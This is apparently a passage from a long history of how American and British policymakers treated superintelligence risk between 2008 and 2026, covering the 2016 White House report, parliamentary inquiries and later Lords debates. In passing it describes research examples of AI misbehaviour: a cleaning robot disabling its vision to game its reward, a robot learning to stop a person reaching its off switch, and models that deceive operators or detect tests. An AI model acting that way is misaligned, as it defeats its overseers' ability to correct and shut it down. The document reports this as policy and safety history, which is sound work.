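In the same slides, Selman recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but "no high urgency for immediate action", and had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. He wrote that five years later, a good fraction of AI researchers felt differently because progress seemed to be accelerating dramatically.

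Selman's main explanation was that machines were starting to see and hear. For fifty years, researchers had built planning and reasoning methods that assumed something else would describe the system's surroundings, but nothing did this well. He noted that even Stanley, the driverless car that Thrun's team built in 2005, drove "blind". Once perception began to work, researchers could connect it to these existing methods, which made many of them useful.

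Deep learning was a large part of this. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s, but they needed far more computing power and data than anyone then had. Selman added that the field had not predicted the advance and that many researchers had given up on neural networks. This weakens the case that experts would see a danger coming in time. Selman also pointed to data gathered from large numbers of people, and to companies such as Google and Facebook, which invested more than the field had ever seen.

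Other evidence fits his dates. In August 2013 the IJCAI conference held a 90-minute panel on what would happen if AI succeeded. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley, chaired it, and the speakers included Thrun, Bryson, and Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute at Oxford. In *IJCAI 2013 Panel*, Bryson (2013) remembered the discussion as "intense but cordial".

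Selman later spoke more firmly about the risk. In *Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017), he was "quite certain" that the risk of catastrophe was not zero, and thought a small chance of so large a harm deserved serious work from some researchers. In the Future of Life Institute's *Bart Selman on the Promises and Perils of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Selman, by then president of AAAI, called the existential threat real, though he did not know how near it was. He still defended the panel, saying that worry had been premature in 2008. He credited the later change partly to Russell and the physicist Max Tegmark, who had pressed the issue, and partly to AI systems that worked. He could not recall a paper on existential risk among the roughly 10,000 submissions to AAAI's conference, but said he would welcome one.

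Other members of the panel changed their views less. In December 2014, Horvitz followed the panel with the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a series of expert reviews based at Stanford University. His founding memo, *Reflections and Framing* (Horvitz, 2014), included loss of control as one of 18 topics. He asked what research would help people understand a dangerous superintelligence, but also wrote that anxieties needed attention "even if they are unwarranted".

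Peter Stone, another member of the 2009 panel, chaired the study's first review, which appeared in September 2016 and covered specialised AI in North American cities up to 2030. In *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact*, Grosz and Stone (2018) explained that the review's writers had given little weight to views they considered too optimistic or too pessimistic, and added that general-purpose AI "remains science fiction". They also credited the review with helping to shape the White House's workshops and reports on AI. AAAI sent the White House its own submission in 2016.

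## The 2016 White House report that set superintelligence aside

In October 2016 the Obama administration published the fullest official argument of the period for giving superintelligence a low priority. The argument takes up about a page of *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), which also covers drones, jobs, weapons and bail hearings. The report came from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the federal government. The council concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence should have "little impact on current policy" and, unlike the AI researchers on the 2009 panel, gave its reasons.

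### Five workshops and 161 responses

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) announced the project on 3 May 2016. A new subcommittee on AI, co-chaired by deputy chief technology officer Ed Felten, began work that month. It had members from 20 departments and agencies, including the CIA and the Social Security Administration, and part of its job was to watch for milestones in AI.

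OSTP then held five public workshops with universities and other partners. The first, in Seattle, covered law and governance. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, said the country would probably soon face the legal questions raised there. The second, which AAAI helped host in Washington, covered AI for social good. Later workshops covered emerging uses, safety and control, and economic effects. More than 2,000 people attended in person.

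The workshop on safety and control took place in Pittsburgh on 28 June. Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that AI algorithms were too opaque for anyone to predict, so developers should list the bad outcomes they could think of and test for each one. Another speaker was Dario Amodei, first author of a new paper called "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. In the paper's running example, a cleaning robot rewarded for an environment free of mess might disable its own vision so that it finds none. The National Science and Technology Council reprinted the paper's list of such problems and summed them up as the difficulty of giving machines common sense. It did not note that they are also small versions of Bostrom's problem, in which a machine pursues the goal its makers wrote down instead of the one they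 meant.

OSTP also asked the public for comments of up to 2,000 words on eleven topics, the third of which was safety and control. In September the White House (2016) released all 161 responses.

### What the two sides asked for

The people most worried about superintelligence did not ask the government to regulate AI. In a response to OSTP, Bostrom wrote that regulation because of these concerns would be "extremely premature and undesirable". He thought existing systems were nowhere near powerful enough to threaten society, and that AI might not be for decades. He wanted the government to pay for technical safety research and to keep in touch with groups that study long-run risks.

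Bostrom listed four research problems that he called "shovel ready":

- keeping a system's behaviour as intended when people can check only a little of its work
- removing a system's incentive to resist interruption
- preventing a system from meeting its objective in a destructive, literal way
- working out what people want from behaviour that is not fully rational

MIRI also recommended against broad regulation. Its researchers feared that a machine would pursue its programmed goals "all too well", not that it would become conscious and rebel. They compared the problem to writing a tax code, where legislators set incentives and hope for good results. Getting those results is hard even when taxpayers have some goodwill and common sense. An advanced AI might have neither, and would act much faster.

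MIRI wanted the technical work to start straight away because nobody knew when breakthroughs would come. Its precedent was probability theory, which mathematicians developed long before modern machine learning and which researchers now use to prove things about how learning systems behave. MIRI also worried that developers who feared losing a race would cut corners on safety, and suggested that policymakers reward developers for cooperating.

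Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who had co-founded a centre for the study of existential risk, asked the government to maintain a standing body with an explicit focus on long-term issues. He warned that without one, short-term concerns would always crowd out long-term ones. He saw no strong reason to think that high intelligence requires a biological brain, or that human ability is a natural limit. He also expected commercial pressure to keep the field moving, because every step toward AGI would be worth a great deal of money.

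AAAI, by contrast, stated in its submission that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence as Bostrom had described it, though it cited no survey. AAAI thought that success at narrow tasks such as the board game Go had given people a false impression of general intelligence, and that the government should not curtail research because of "false perceptions of threat".

AAAI nevertheless said that research on making AI safer and more robust was urgent. It proposed a new discipline of AI safety engineering, arguing that losing control of an AI system is no different from losing control of any other autonomous system. It also asked the government to consider limiting the speed and scale of automated decisions in some settings so that people could oversee them, which was more intrusive than anything Bostrom had proposed.

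The US Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business federation, wrote that fears of "rogue AI" depend on the idea that machines can become sentient. That misses MIRI's point, because MIRI had argued that a capable machine with a badly chosen goal could be dangerous even without being sentient. The Chamber thought existing laws already covered AI well and that misconceptions about AI could lead to reckless regulation.

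Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, wrote that doomsday scenarios "belong in science fiction novels and high-school debate clubs". He put the burden of proof on those who wanted regulation, because nobody could quantify the risk, while AI was already bringing benefits in medicine and elsewhere. He wanted regulators to stay out until the prospect of harm was realistic enough to support a cost-benefit case for intervening.

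Both camps gave the White House much the same answer on regulation, and the council reported a general consensus among commenters against broad rules. They disagreed mainly over whether the control problem deserved its own funding and staff. Industry did little to push for either. Bostrom had named Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the AI company DeepMind, among the experts who shared his concerns, but DeepMind's submission covered healthcare, data, jobs, bias and autonomous weapons and did not mention superintelligence.

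### The council's argument

The National Science and Technology Council gave a fair account of the fear that an intelligence explosion might put machines beyond human understanding or control and leave people "extinct at worst". It attributed the scenario to science fiction and recent remarks by industry leaders, and did not mention Good, Vinge or Bostrom in the passage. It then said many researchers held a more optimistic view of the future, in which machines work safely as assistants and teammates.

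Its case for low priority has three premises:

1. AGI is at least decades away.
2. In the near to medium term, the government should adopt almost the same policies whether or not the fears are justified.
3. The best way to prepare for the later risks is to work on present ones, such as security, privacy and safety, while also funding research on longer-term capabilities and how to manage them.

The council concluded that superintelligence should not be "the main driver" of AI policy, though it accepted that it was prudent to give the possibility some attention.

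The council based the first premise on what it called the consensus of private-sector experts. It added that decades of attempts to extend narrow systems into general ones had made little progress. It also recalled that the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would beat people at chess within ten years, though it took forty. In a cover letter, two of Obama's senior technology officials, John Holdren and Megan Smith, called human-level machine intelligence "very unlikely" within 20 years.

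That confidence looks odd beside a later footnote in the report, which cites a large review finding that technology forecasts more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. This is as good a reason to doubt officials who ruled out AGI before 2036 as it is to doubt anyone who promised it by 2030. The council also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who answered gave AGI at least an even chance of arriving by 2040.

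Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, also thought the council had misjudged the scale of the change. In SSEC's *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI*, he objected to the council's comparison of AI with mobile computing. He wrote that a better comparison was the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew this and did not want to alarm the public.

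The second premise matters more than the first. If the right policies are the same either way, officials don't need to know when AGI will arrive or whether it will be dangerous.

The council still told its AI subcommittee to monitor progress and report regularly to senior officials, especially about milestones. It said the government should also watch progress in other countries, and that companies should tell the government when a milestone was near. The council wanted more basic and long-term AI research, and a mature field of safety engineering, as AAAI had suggested. None of its 23 numbered recommendations mentioned AGI or superintelligence by name, but the administration's companion plan for AI research had a short passage on long-term safety. The plan called for work on systems that might improve themselves, including ways to confine them and to teach them human values.

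This puts the report on the third step of the scale of policy attention, recommendation. There is a weak case for the fourth step, because the subcommittee's members were responsible for watching for milestones, though they all had other work.

Those who had warned about superintelligence were pleased. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* called the result "very promising" and the advice on AGI reasonable. The report partly met the requests in Bostrom's submission, which had asked for safety research, contact with experts and no regulation. He got no regulation and a general endorsement of safety research, but the council did not give the research a budget or take up Price's idea of a body devoted to the long term.

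### Whether the same policies suit both worlds

Governments have since adopted several policies for the most advanced models. In October 2023 a presidential order required developers of the largest models to share the results of safety tests with the government. A California law of 2025 requires large developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they will assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents. The table shows which policies an official would have wanted in each of the two worlds the council had in mind.

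| Policy | If only present harms matter | If the fears are justified |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for bias, accuracy and reliability | Yes | Yes |
| Tests of whether a model can deceive or evade its operators | Little reason to pay for them | Yes, before release |
| Incident reports | Yes, as in aviation | Yes, including incidents inside laboratories |
| Published frameworks for catastrophic risk | Perhaps, against misuse by criminals | Yes |
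| Research on controlling machines more capable than people | A little, as basic science | Much more, and early |
| Faster AI research in general | Yes | Only if work on control keeps up |

The premise holds for ordinary testing and incident reports. If a policy is right whether or not superintelligence is a concern, that is a reason to adopt it promptly, but the council did not propose a general system for reporting AI incidents. It asked federal agencies to check that AI used in important decisions about individuals was effective and fair, and encouraged the transport department to share more safety data.

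The two worlds differ most in the last row. The government spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, and the council wanted more. It quoted Jason Furman, Obama's chief economist, whose biggest worry about AI was that there would not be enough of it. More funding for AI in general is sensible if AI is a useful technology with some manageable faults, but it could bring the danger closer if nobody knows how to control the most advanced form. In a submission printed in the OSTP collection, the Future of Life Institute therefore asked that at least 5% of AI funding go to safety and related work. Five percent of the $1.2 billion the government expected to spend in 2016 would have been $60 million. The council did not set a share for this work.

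Some researchers were already working out how policy for superintelligence should differ from policy in other areas. In *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016) looked for considerations that deserve more weight for superintelligence. If they were right that such considerations exist, the best policy for a world with superintelligence must at some point differ from the best policy for a world without it.

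The council's claim is partly defensible because the council wrote "almost exactly the same" and limited the claim to the near and medium term. In 2016 no model was capable enough for a test of deception to reveal much, and a law on catastrophic risk would have had nothing to regulate. The claim was close to true for regulation, and Bostrom and MIRI agreed. It was weaker for research and for building expertise inside government, because both take years and have to start before they are needed.

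The third premise has similar limits. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the paper about the cleaning robot, covers two of the problems on Bostrom's list: overseeing systems with little feedback and stopping them from gaming their objectives. Work on ordinary machines could clearly help with advanced ones in these areas. But much current safety work doesn't help with advanced machines. For example, an engineer who removes racial bias from a bail algorithm learns something about testing software but very little about machines that can detect tests.

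### What early preparation might be worth

A simple calculation shows where the disagreement lies. All the numbers here are invented.

Suppose that a research programme on control costs $100 million a year for ten years, or $1 billion in all. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a loss of control that would cost $10 trillion, and that the programme would reduce this chance by a tenth, to 0.9%. The expected saving is:

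0.001 × $10 trillion = $10 billion

The programme is worth ten times what it costs, even though it will probably turn out to have been unnecessary.

Now suppose people might get a clear warning in time, and research started then would work just as well. Early research then helps only if the warning doesn't come. If the chance of a good warning is 80%, the expected saving falls to $2 billion, still twice the cost. At 90% the saving equals the cost, and at 95% it is only $500 million, so waiting is better.

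Two other changes to the assumptions favour waiting. Researchers who start early may prepare for the wrong kind of machine. If that makes half of their work useless, the programme covers its cost only if the chance of a good warning is 80% or lower. And if the chance of disaster is one in ten thousand instead of one in a hundred, the expected saving even with no warning is $100 million, a tenth of the programme's cost.

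The size of the loss is the most troublesome number. There is no agreed value for human extinction, and anyone who makes the loss large enough can justify almost any spending on almost any danger. Hagemann's demand for a measurable risk is a reasonable defence against that, but it means treating a risk that nobody can measure as if it were zero.

### Would anyone see it coming?

Obama himself made the case for waiting in an interview with Wired that October. According to the extracts MIRI published, he thought AGI was still "a reasonably long way away" and had told his national security team to worry more about nearer dangers. He saw some sense in having benchmarks, as a precaution, that would show general intelligence developing. If AGI took three or five decades, he said, later generations "are going to be able to see it coming and figure it out".

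This works only if the signs appear early enough, people recognise them, and enough time remains to solve the problem. Obama's remark mostly concerns the first condition.

The National Science and Technology Council had asked researchers what the signs of progress would be. Some expected single systems to take on broader and less structured tasks, such as a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person can. Others expected one method to replace several that each suited a different kind of problem. A third group looked for progress on specific technical challenges, most often transfer learning, in which a system applies what it learned on one task to others. The council gave the example of a model that, having learned to translate English into Spanish, could quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or to write poetry in Russian.

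Transfer learning came first, with early results a month after the report. In November 2016, Google researchers described a system that could translate between Korean and Japanese, although they had trained it only to translate each language to and from English. By 2020, OpenAI's language model GPT-3 could translate, answer questions and write poetry after seeing a few examples of what the user wanted.

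AI methods became more unified over the next several years. In 2017 Google researchers introduced the transformer, a neural network design, for translation, and others soon used it for images, computer code and much else. In 2022 DeepMind trained a single network, Gato, to play video games, caption pictures, hold a conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm, though it was mediocre at many of these tasks.

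AI improved unevenly at broader tasks, with office work well ahead of housework. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that the best models had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person 50 minutes. That length had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019, and it has kept growing. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were new to it, but the robot still made mistakes and was much worse than a competent cleaner.

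Obama was therefore right that there would be signs, though two of the three had appeared within six years instead of over several decades. Recognising them was harder. The council had noticed that people often stop regarding a problem as one for AI once someone has solved it, so a milestone can seem less significant as soon as it is reached. The council also warned that commercial competition might make laboratories more secretive, which would make progress harder to follow. The administration that set up the monitoring had only three months left in office.

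The case for waiting is stronger than it may look now. Officials in 2016 could not have known that language models would lead the field, and rules written for that year's systems would probably not have covered them. Few people worked on AI safety, so a large budget might have gone to weak projects. AI was also already causing harm. The council cited a ProPublica investigation into apparent racial bias in risk scores that some judges used, and a photo-captioning system that had labelled dark-skinned people as gorillas.

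Early work did not guarantee success, either. MIRI had been studying the control problem for years by 2016, but in 2024 it announced that its research was very unlikely to succeed in time and began campaigning for an international halt. One can take this as evidence that the early money would have been wasted, or that the work should have started sooner and on a larger scale.

The case for waiting does not justify waiting without a plan. The council asked for reports on milestones but did not say what the government should do when AI reached one. It could have attached a response to each milestone, such as reviewing the "same policies" premise once a single system could learn many unrelated tasks. That would have taken very little effort and would have suited both people who thought AGI was fifteen years away and people who thought it was fifty.

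### Sacramento and the security commission

In January 2017, AI researchers and others met at Asilomar, where the 2009 panel had also met, and agreed on 23 principles for AI, several of which concern the long term. These included avoiding strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI, placing strict safety and control measures on systems that improve or copy themselves, and planning against catastrophic and existential risks in proportion to their expected impact.

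In August 2018, California's legislature passed a resolution, ACR 215, endorsing all 23 principles as guiding values for the development of AI and for related public policy. This formally backed the idea that existential risk from AI needs planning, which the White House had not quite done. But the resolution created no office, provided no money and required nobody to do anything.

That same month Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google. Its final report of March 2021 ran to more than 700 pages and was mainly about competition with China. The commissioners warned that the United States was not prepared to defend itself or compete in the AI era. In a brief passage on more general AI, they advised the government to monitor advances and invest in keeping systems in line with human goals and values. The council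 had recommended much the same in 2016, before GPT-3 and most of the other signs. The commissioners were far more specific about speed, and wanted federal spending on non-defence AI research to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026.

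## The British Parliament's inquiries of 2016 and 2018

It is hard to argue that British policymakers neglected superintelligence because they had not heard of it. Two of the best-known institutes studying existential risk, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, were at Oxford and Cambridge respectively. DeepMind had its offices a few miles from Parliament. Both institutes gave evidence to a committee of MPs in 2016, and Cambridge researchers gave evidence again after the House of Lords, the unelected upper house, set up its own committee in 2017.

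Both inquiries were run by select committees, which question witnesses and advise ministers but cannot pass laws or spend public money. Either committee could at most have made a recommendation about superintelligence, which is the third step on the scale of policy attention.

### What the institutes told MPs

According to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016), MPs took up the subject because the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy when they asked for one. The committee invited submissions on jobs, economic benefits, research funding, and social, legal and ethical issues. It received 67 and heard 12 witnesses.

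Huw Price, the Cambridge philosopher who later also wrote to the White House, looked furthest ahead. In *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he reminded MPs that Good had tried to estimate the value of an ultraintelligent machine. Good took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the economy, and guessed that the machine might be worth a million times as much, or one "mega-Keynes". But Good added that the sign was uncertain, so the machine might do that much harm instead.

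Price also made the argument about commercial pressure that he later repeated to the White House. He asked for the same kind of standing body on the long-term future of AI, under the government's chief scientific adviser. He did not think a single decisive intervention would work, because the field would keep changing.

The Oxford and Cambridge institutes made a similar proposal in a joint submission with two other groups. They wanted a "Warnock-style" commission, named after the philosopher Mary Warnock, who chaired an official inquiry into fertility treatment and embryo research in the early 1980s. Her inquiry led to a law and a regulator, and many British scientists regard it as a model for handling an alarming technology.

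### "No one in this room"

The committee took its first oral evidence on 24 May 2016. The chair, Nicola Blackwood, opened by contrasting Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon" with the view that general AI was decades away. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016) shows that members returned to loss of control several times, usually by mentioning a film.

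Jim Dowd asked whether the public feared that people were creating something they might not be able to control. Philip Nelson, who chaired the body representing Britain's research councils, replied that driverless cars being tested in California had fewer accidents than ordinary ones. He thought testing and regulation should allay such fears. That is a good answer about cars, but it holds only if a machine behaves in use as it did in testing.

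Graham Stringer then apologised for asking "the 'Terminator' question", which was whether AI might get out of control even in the medium term, and if not, why not. Rob Buckingham, a robotics engineer, warned that following the science fiction too far would distract from jobs and growth. Nick Jennings, who represented the Royal Society and had recently been a government chief scientific adviser, said that "no one in this room would be troubled by that during their lifetime". He reasoned that the leap from existing methods was very hard and nobody knew how to make it. When Stringer pressed the panel on the more distant future, Nelson said that regulating the technology properly would prevent those scenarios, and Stringer moved on to productivity.

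Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute spoke next. He told MPs that, across several surveys, the average AI expert gave human-level AI an even chance of arriving by some point between 2040 and 2050, and about a 10% chance of arriving in the 2020s. He added that people who choose to work on AI may be optimists.

An MP aged 45 that day would be 79 in 2050, so these figures are hard to reconcile with Jennings's remark. The two men were answering slightly different questions, since human-level AI might arrive and stay under control. But Jennings had also called general AI "an extremely long way away", and no member asked either of them to explain the difference.

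Cotton-Barratt told MPs that it was too early for definitive answers to the long-term questions and that legislators should not try to write any. He asked them only to check that rules made for current systems would still work if AI became far more capable. In its account of his evidence, the Future of Humanity Institute described this as not assuming that AI has a clear upper limit.

He was firmer about research. Blackwood asked whether it was too early to work on ways of verifying what a learning system would do, or whether too few people were doing it. He said the problem was mostly that too few people were. With most technologies he would have advised waiting, because research gets easier once there is something to study, but he made an exception for AI because its effects might be so extreme. He also said that aligning machines with human interests might be easy or hard, that reasonable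 people disagreed about which, and that the government should not assume it was easy. He said the government could pay academics to study the question or do the research itself.

He shared the session with Richard Moyes of Article 36, a weapons campaign group. Moyes said he had no idea about the future of general intelligence, which was not his field. Much of the session then dealt with autonomous weapons, where MPs could ask what British policy was and whether it should change.

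### What reached the report

The committee published its report on 12 October 2016, the same day the White House published its own. The report gave general AI one paragraph in the introduction, which described a continuing debate about whether such AI was possible and when it might arrive. The paragraph omitted Cotton-Barratt's dates. It ended with a warning from Stephen Hawking and three other scientists that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever", but the committee did not say whether it agreed.

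More of the institutes' concerns appeared under the heading "Safety and Control", where the MPs discussed how to check that a system does what its makers intended. They mentioned "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and reported that DeepMind and Oxford were developing a "kill switch". The Future of Humanity Institute identified this as work by Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and its own Stuart Armstrong.

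The work was more complicated than its newspaper name suggested. Orseau and Armstrong imagined a robot that can either sort boxes indoors or earn a larger reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. The robot loses reward each time, so it may learn to stay indoors. A more capable system may learn to prevent the person from reaching the switch. Orseau and Armstrong showed that one common learning method already ignores such interruptions when it estimates which actions are best, and that a small change gives another method the same property. The problem was a small version of Bostrom's worry about switching a machine off, but the committee's report discussed it among ordinary questions of software testing.

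The table compares what the institutes and their researchers wanted with what they got.

| Request in 2016 | The committee's response |
|---|---|
| A "Warnock-style" commission | Recommended a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science |
| A standing body devoted to the long term | Asked the Commission to study "recent and potential developments", without a separate long-term task |
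| Rules that would still work for much more capable AI | Thought it too soon for sector-wide rules, but wanted scrutiny to begin at once |
| Public support for research on aligning AI | Described safety research but recommended no money for it |

The Commission's proposed duties included advising on "any regulation required on limits to its progression", meaning the progress of AI. Read literally, this went further than anything the White House wrote that day, since the people most afraid of superintelligence would later demand limits on progress. But the committee did not explain the phrase. The key ethical issues it listed were verification, transparency, bias, accountability, privacy and safety, and it illustrated bias partly with Kate Crawford's argument about systems trained mostly on white faces. The report therefore clearly mentions general AI, but only on a generous reading does it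 make a recommendation about it.

Another part of Oxford had more influence on the MPs, who gave work and skills a whole chapter. The Oxford Martin School (2016), which also housed the Future of Humanity Institute, pointed out that two of its researchers in economics and engineering had supplied evidence that 35% of British jobs were at high risk of automation within 10 to 20 years. This was also an uncertain forecast, but it included a percentage and a list of occupations, and there was an obvious response, which was to train people.

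Three of the committee's members had also visited DeepMind in June and met two of its founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Demis Hassabis. The committee's note of the visit covers Go, kidney disease, ethics and keeping AI within "defined constraints", but does not mention superintelligence.

The Turing Institute wrote to the committee about the proposed Commission nine days after the report came out, according to UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* (2016). The government never set up the Commission. In November 2017 it instead announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The name suggests that the idea had moved far from the one Price had in mind.

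### The Lords hear the case again

The House of Lords appointed a committee on AI in June 2017, chaired by the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones. The committee issued its call for evidence on 19 July. That evening two all-party groups, which are informal clubs of MPs and peers, held a meeting on AI's long-term risks that any peer could have attended. The APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* lists the speakers as including Bostrom, the best-known advocate of the argument about superintelligence, Joanna Bryson, Shahar Avin of the Cambridge centre, and Ed Felten, who had helped run the White House's work on AI. The astronomer Martin Rees, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre and a member of the Lords, chaired the meeting.

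The committee took much more evidence than the MPs had, with 223 written submissions and 57 witnesses. It visited DeepMind in September. In November it went to Cambridge, where it met Microsoft, two start-ups and researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which Price directed.

In *Written Evidence to Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, Beard (2017) began with the benefits of AI rather than the risk of extinction, and argued that the committee should care about who received those benefits as well as how large they were. Five colleagues contributed, most of them from Cambridge's existential risk centre. This approach was sensible for a committee that Parliament had asked to consider economic, ethical and social effects. It also meant that specialists in human extinction were giving peers more material on present harms and the distribution of wealth.

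The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK* in April 2018. In the report's best-known sentence, which is in the summary, the peers wrote that they had discussed superintelligent machines but believed the real opportunities and risks were "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". They thought many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality".

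The report's first chapter gives some of the reasoning. The committee explained that "artificial intelligence" would mean narrow AI unless it said otherwise, because narrow systems had progressed and were likely to affect people most. It said there had been "little to no progress" on artificial general intelligence, citing one submission, from the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge. This was a fair summary of what most AI researchers thought in 2018, but it covered only past progress, not how long it would take to build such a system or what would happen if someone did.

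The committee returned to superintelligence in a chapter on public understanding, where it reported that many AI researchers blamed Hollywood and the press for the public's fears. Witnesses said their stories drew attention to remote threats, including superintelligence, and away from immediate ones. The committee cited the technology writer John Naughton and the AI researcher Toby Walsh on this point. Some witnesses also feared a public backlash like the one against genetically modified crops, as members of Congress had in 2003.

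This placed superintelligence among the misunderstandings that better communication might correct. The peers had good reason to distrust the coverage. Sarah O'Connor of the Financial Times told them that putting robots or AI in a headline guaranteed twice as many clicks. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a member of the committee, later recalled that the press had wanted a killer-robot headline. Legislators who have watched reporters ask for such a headline will be reluctant to supply one. But bad newspaper stories about a danger are not evidence of how large it is, and Bostrom had also complained about the robot pictures.

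The peers did treat existential risk researchers as credible sources on other subjects. Their report opens with an imaginary day in a world of AI, in which someone receives a fake email that imitates a partner's writing style. A footnote credits a report by the Oxford and Cambridge institutes and others on the malicious use of AI. The committee also relied on Luke Muehlhauser's study for Open Philanthropy when it described the history of overconfident predictions.

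The imaginary day includes faked video of an MP and a telephone agent that a caller mistakes for a person, both of which became familiar within a few years. The committee was less accurate about where progress would come from. It wanted Britain to look beyond deep learning, which needs large amounts of data, and doubted that the excitement about AI would last indefinitely. Deep learning with far more data and computing power then produced the language models that changed the debate.

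Some readers objected to the "mundane" finding at the time. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) said the omission concerned it. It asked sarcastically what sort of fantasist would fear superintelligent machines, then named Hawking, who had died the previous month. Citing Hawking, a physicist, does not answer Wooldridge's point about AI research. A better objection is that the passages containing "mundane" and "remote" address when superintelligence might arrive, but not whether it would be hard to control.

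The committee came closest to that in a proposed code of five principles. The fifth was that nobody should ever give AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people. This covers power that people hand over deliberately, as with a weapon, but not the kind that concerned Bostrom, which a machine acquires because it is useful for some other goal.

The peers also recommended that Britain help convene a global summit on norms for AI. Britain held one at Bletchley Park five years later, with extreme risks at the top of the agenda. But the 2018 proposal had nothing to do with superintelligence, so the inquiry reaches only the second step of the scale, assessment. Rees, a founder of the Cambridge centre whose researchers had given evidence to the inquiry, spoke when the full House debated the report in November 2018.

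### One sentence in the 2021 strategy

The government went further than either committee in its National AI Strategy of September 2021. It said it took seriously the long-term risk of non-aligned artificial general intelligence and the unforeseeable changes this would mean for Britain and the world. "Non-aligned" means pursuing goals that people did not intend. The government also said that concern about such systems was not confined to the fringes of the field. Neither ChatGPT nor public alarm prompted these statements, which counts against the view that ministers only respond to events.

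The strategy gave the Office for Artificial Intelligence, a small unit that coordinated policy across departments, the job of organising how government would assess long-term AI safety, including whether officials had enough technical expertise. This is a recommendation assigned to a specific body, and there is a weak case for counting it as the fourth step, money or staff. The case is about as weak as it was for the White House subcommittee in 2016, because the office had plenty of other work and the strategy set aside no budget for this task. Dedicated money and a dedicated team came in 2023, with the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute.

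Parliament heard from Cambridge researchers again when the House of Lords Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning, which reported in December 2021, questioned Simon Beard and Stephen Cave, head of the Leverhulme centre, about risks from technology. The committee was studying extreme risks of every kind, so witnesses, unusually, did not have to explain why an unlikely disaster was worth discussing.

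### The Lords after ChatGPT

The Lords remained sceptical at first after powerful language models arrived. In February 2024, their Communications and Digital Committee published a report on these models that called apocalyptic fears exaggerated. The committee judged it almost certain that existential risks would not materialise within three years, and highly likely that they would not within ten. It worried that the government had become too preoccupied with them and was neglecting nearer-term risks and economic opportunities.

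This resembles the position in 2018, with two differences. The peers now gave time periods and degrees of confidence, which later readers can check. They also asked the AI Safety Institute to publish an assessment of the engineering routes by which AI might cause a catastrophe, and of the warning signs. The committee therefore reached the third step even though it called the fears exaggerated, while its predecessor had been more polite about them but had not got that far. This was possible partly because the institute now existed.

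By the winter of 2025–26, peers were often discussing superintelligence by name. In December 2025 one asked the government for its assessment of the risks. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, replying for the government, said there was considerable uncertainty but the possibility of AGI and superintelligence "must be taken seriously", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a web page that reprints parliamentary records. She said the AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, was building an evidence base. The wording is close to that of 2021, though by this time the government had several years of testing to draw on.

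Lord Fairfax secured a debate on 8 January 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records that he asked ministers to protect humanity from risks "including extinction" and feared they might have only about five years. The next speaker, Lord Colgrain, thanked him and began with AI's potential as a driving force for the country. An expert witness gave a committee a similar range, according to a transcript on the UK Parliament website. Some of the witness's colleagues thought people might have as little as five years to work out what to do, and the witness could not say with any certainty that it would take more than 20, whereas Jennings had told MPs that they would not live to be troubled by it.

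Two weeks later a peer reminded ministers of what Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* describes as a promise to consult and legislate on AGI and superintelligence. Labour's 2024 manifesto had promised binding rules for the few companies building the most powerful models, but the government had not yet introduced a bill. On 26 January another peer observed that some of the developers had repeatedly asked for tighter controls. In the same exchange, which Westminster Brief also reprints, the minister said Britain had to engage with developers and governments abroad because development was global.

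### The case for a moratorium

On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath led a debate on whether countries should agree to stop developing superintelligent AI. Lord Tarassenko, an engineer, said it would be very hard to give an intelligent speech on the subject in the four minutes each speaker had. He used part of his time to define the term, drawing on a Google DeepMind paper that ranks AI against human ability on five levels, from that of an unskilled person to superhuman. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI Debate* (2026) records his definition.

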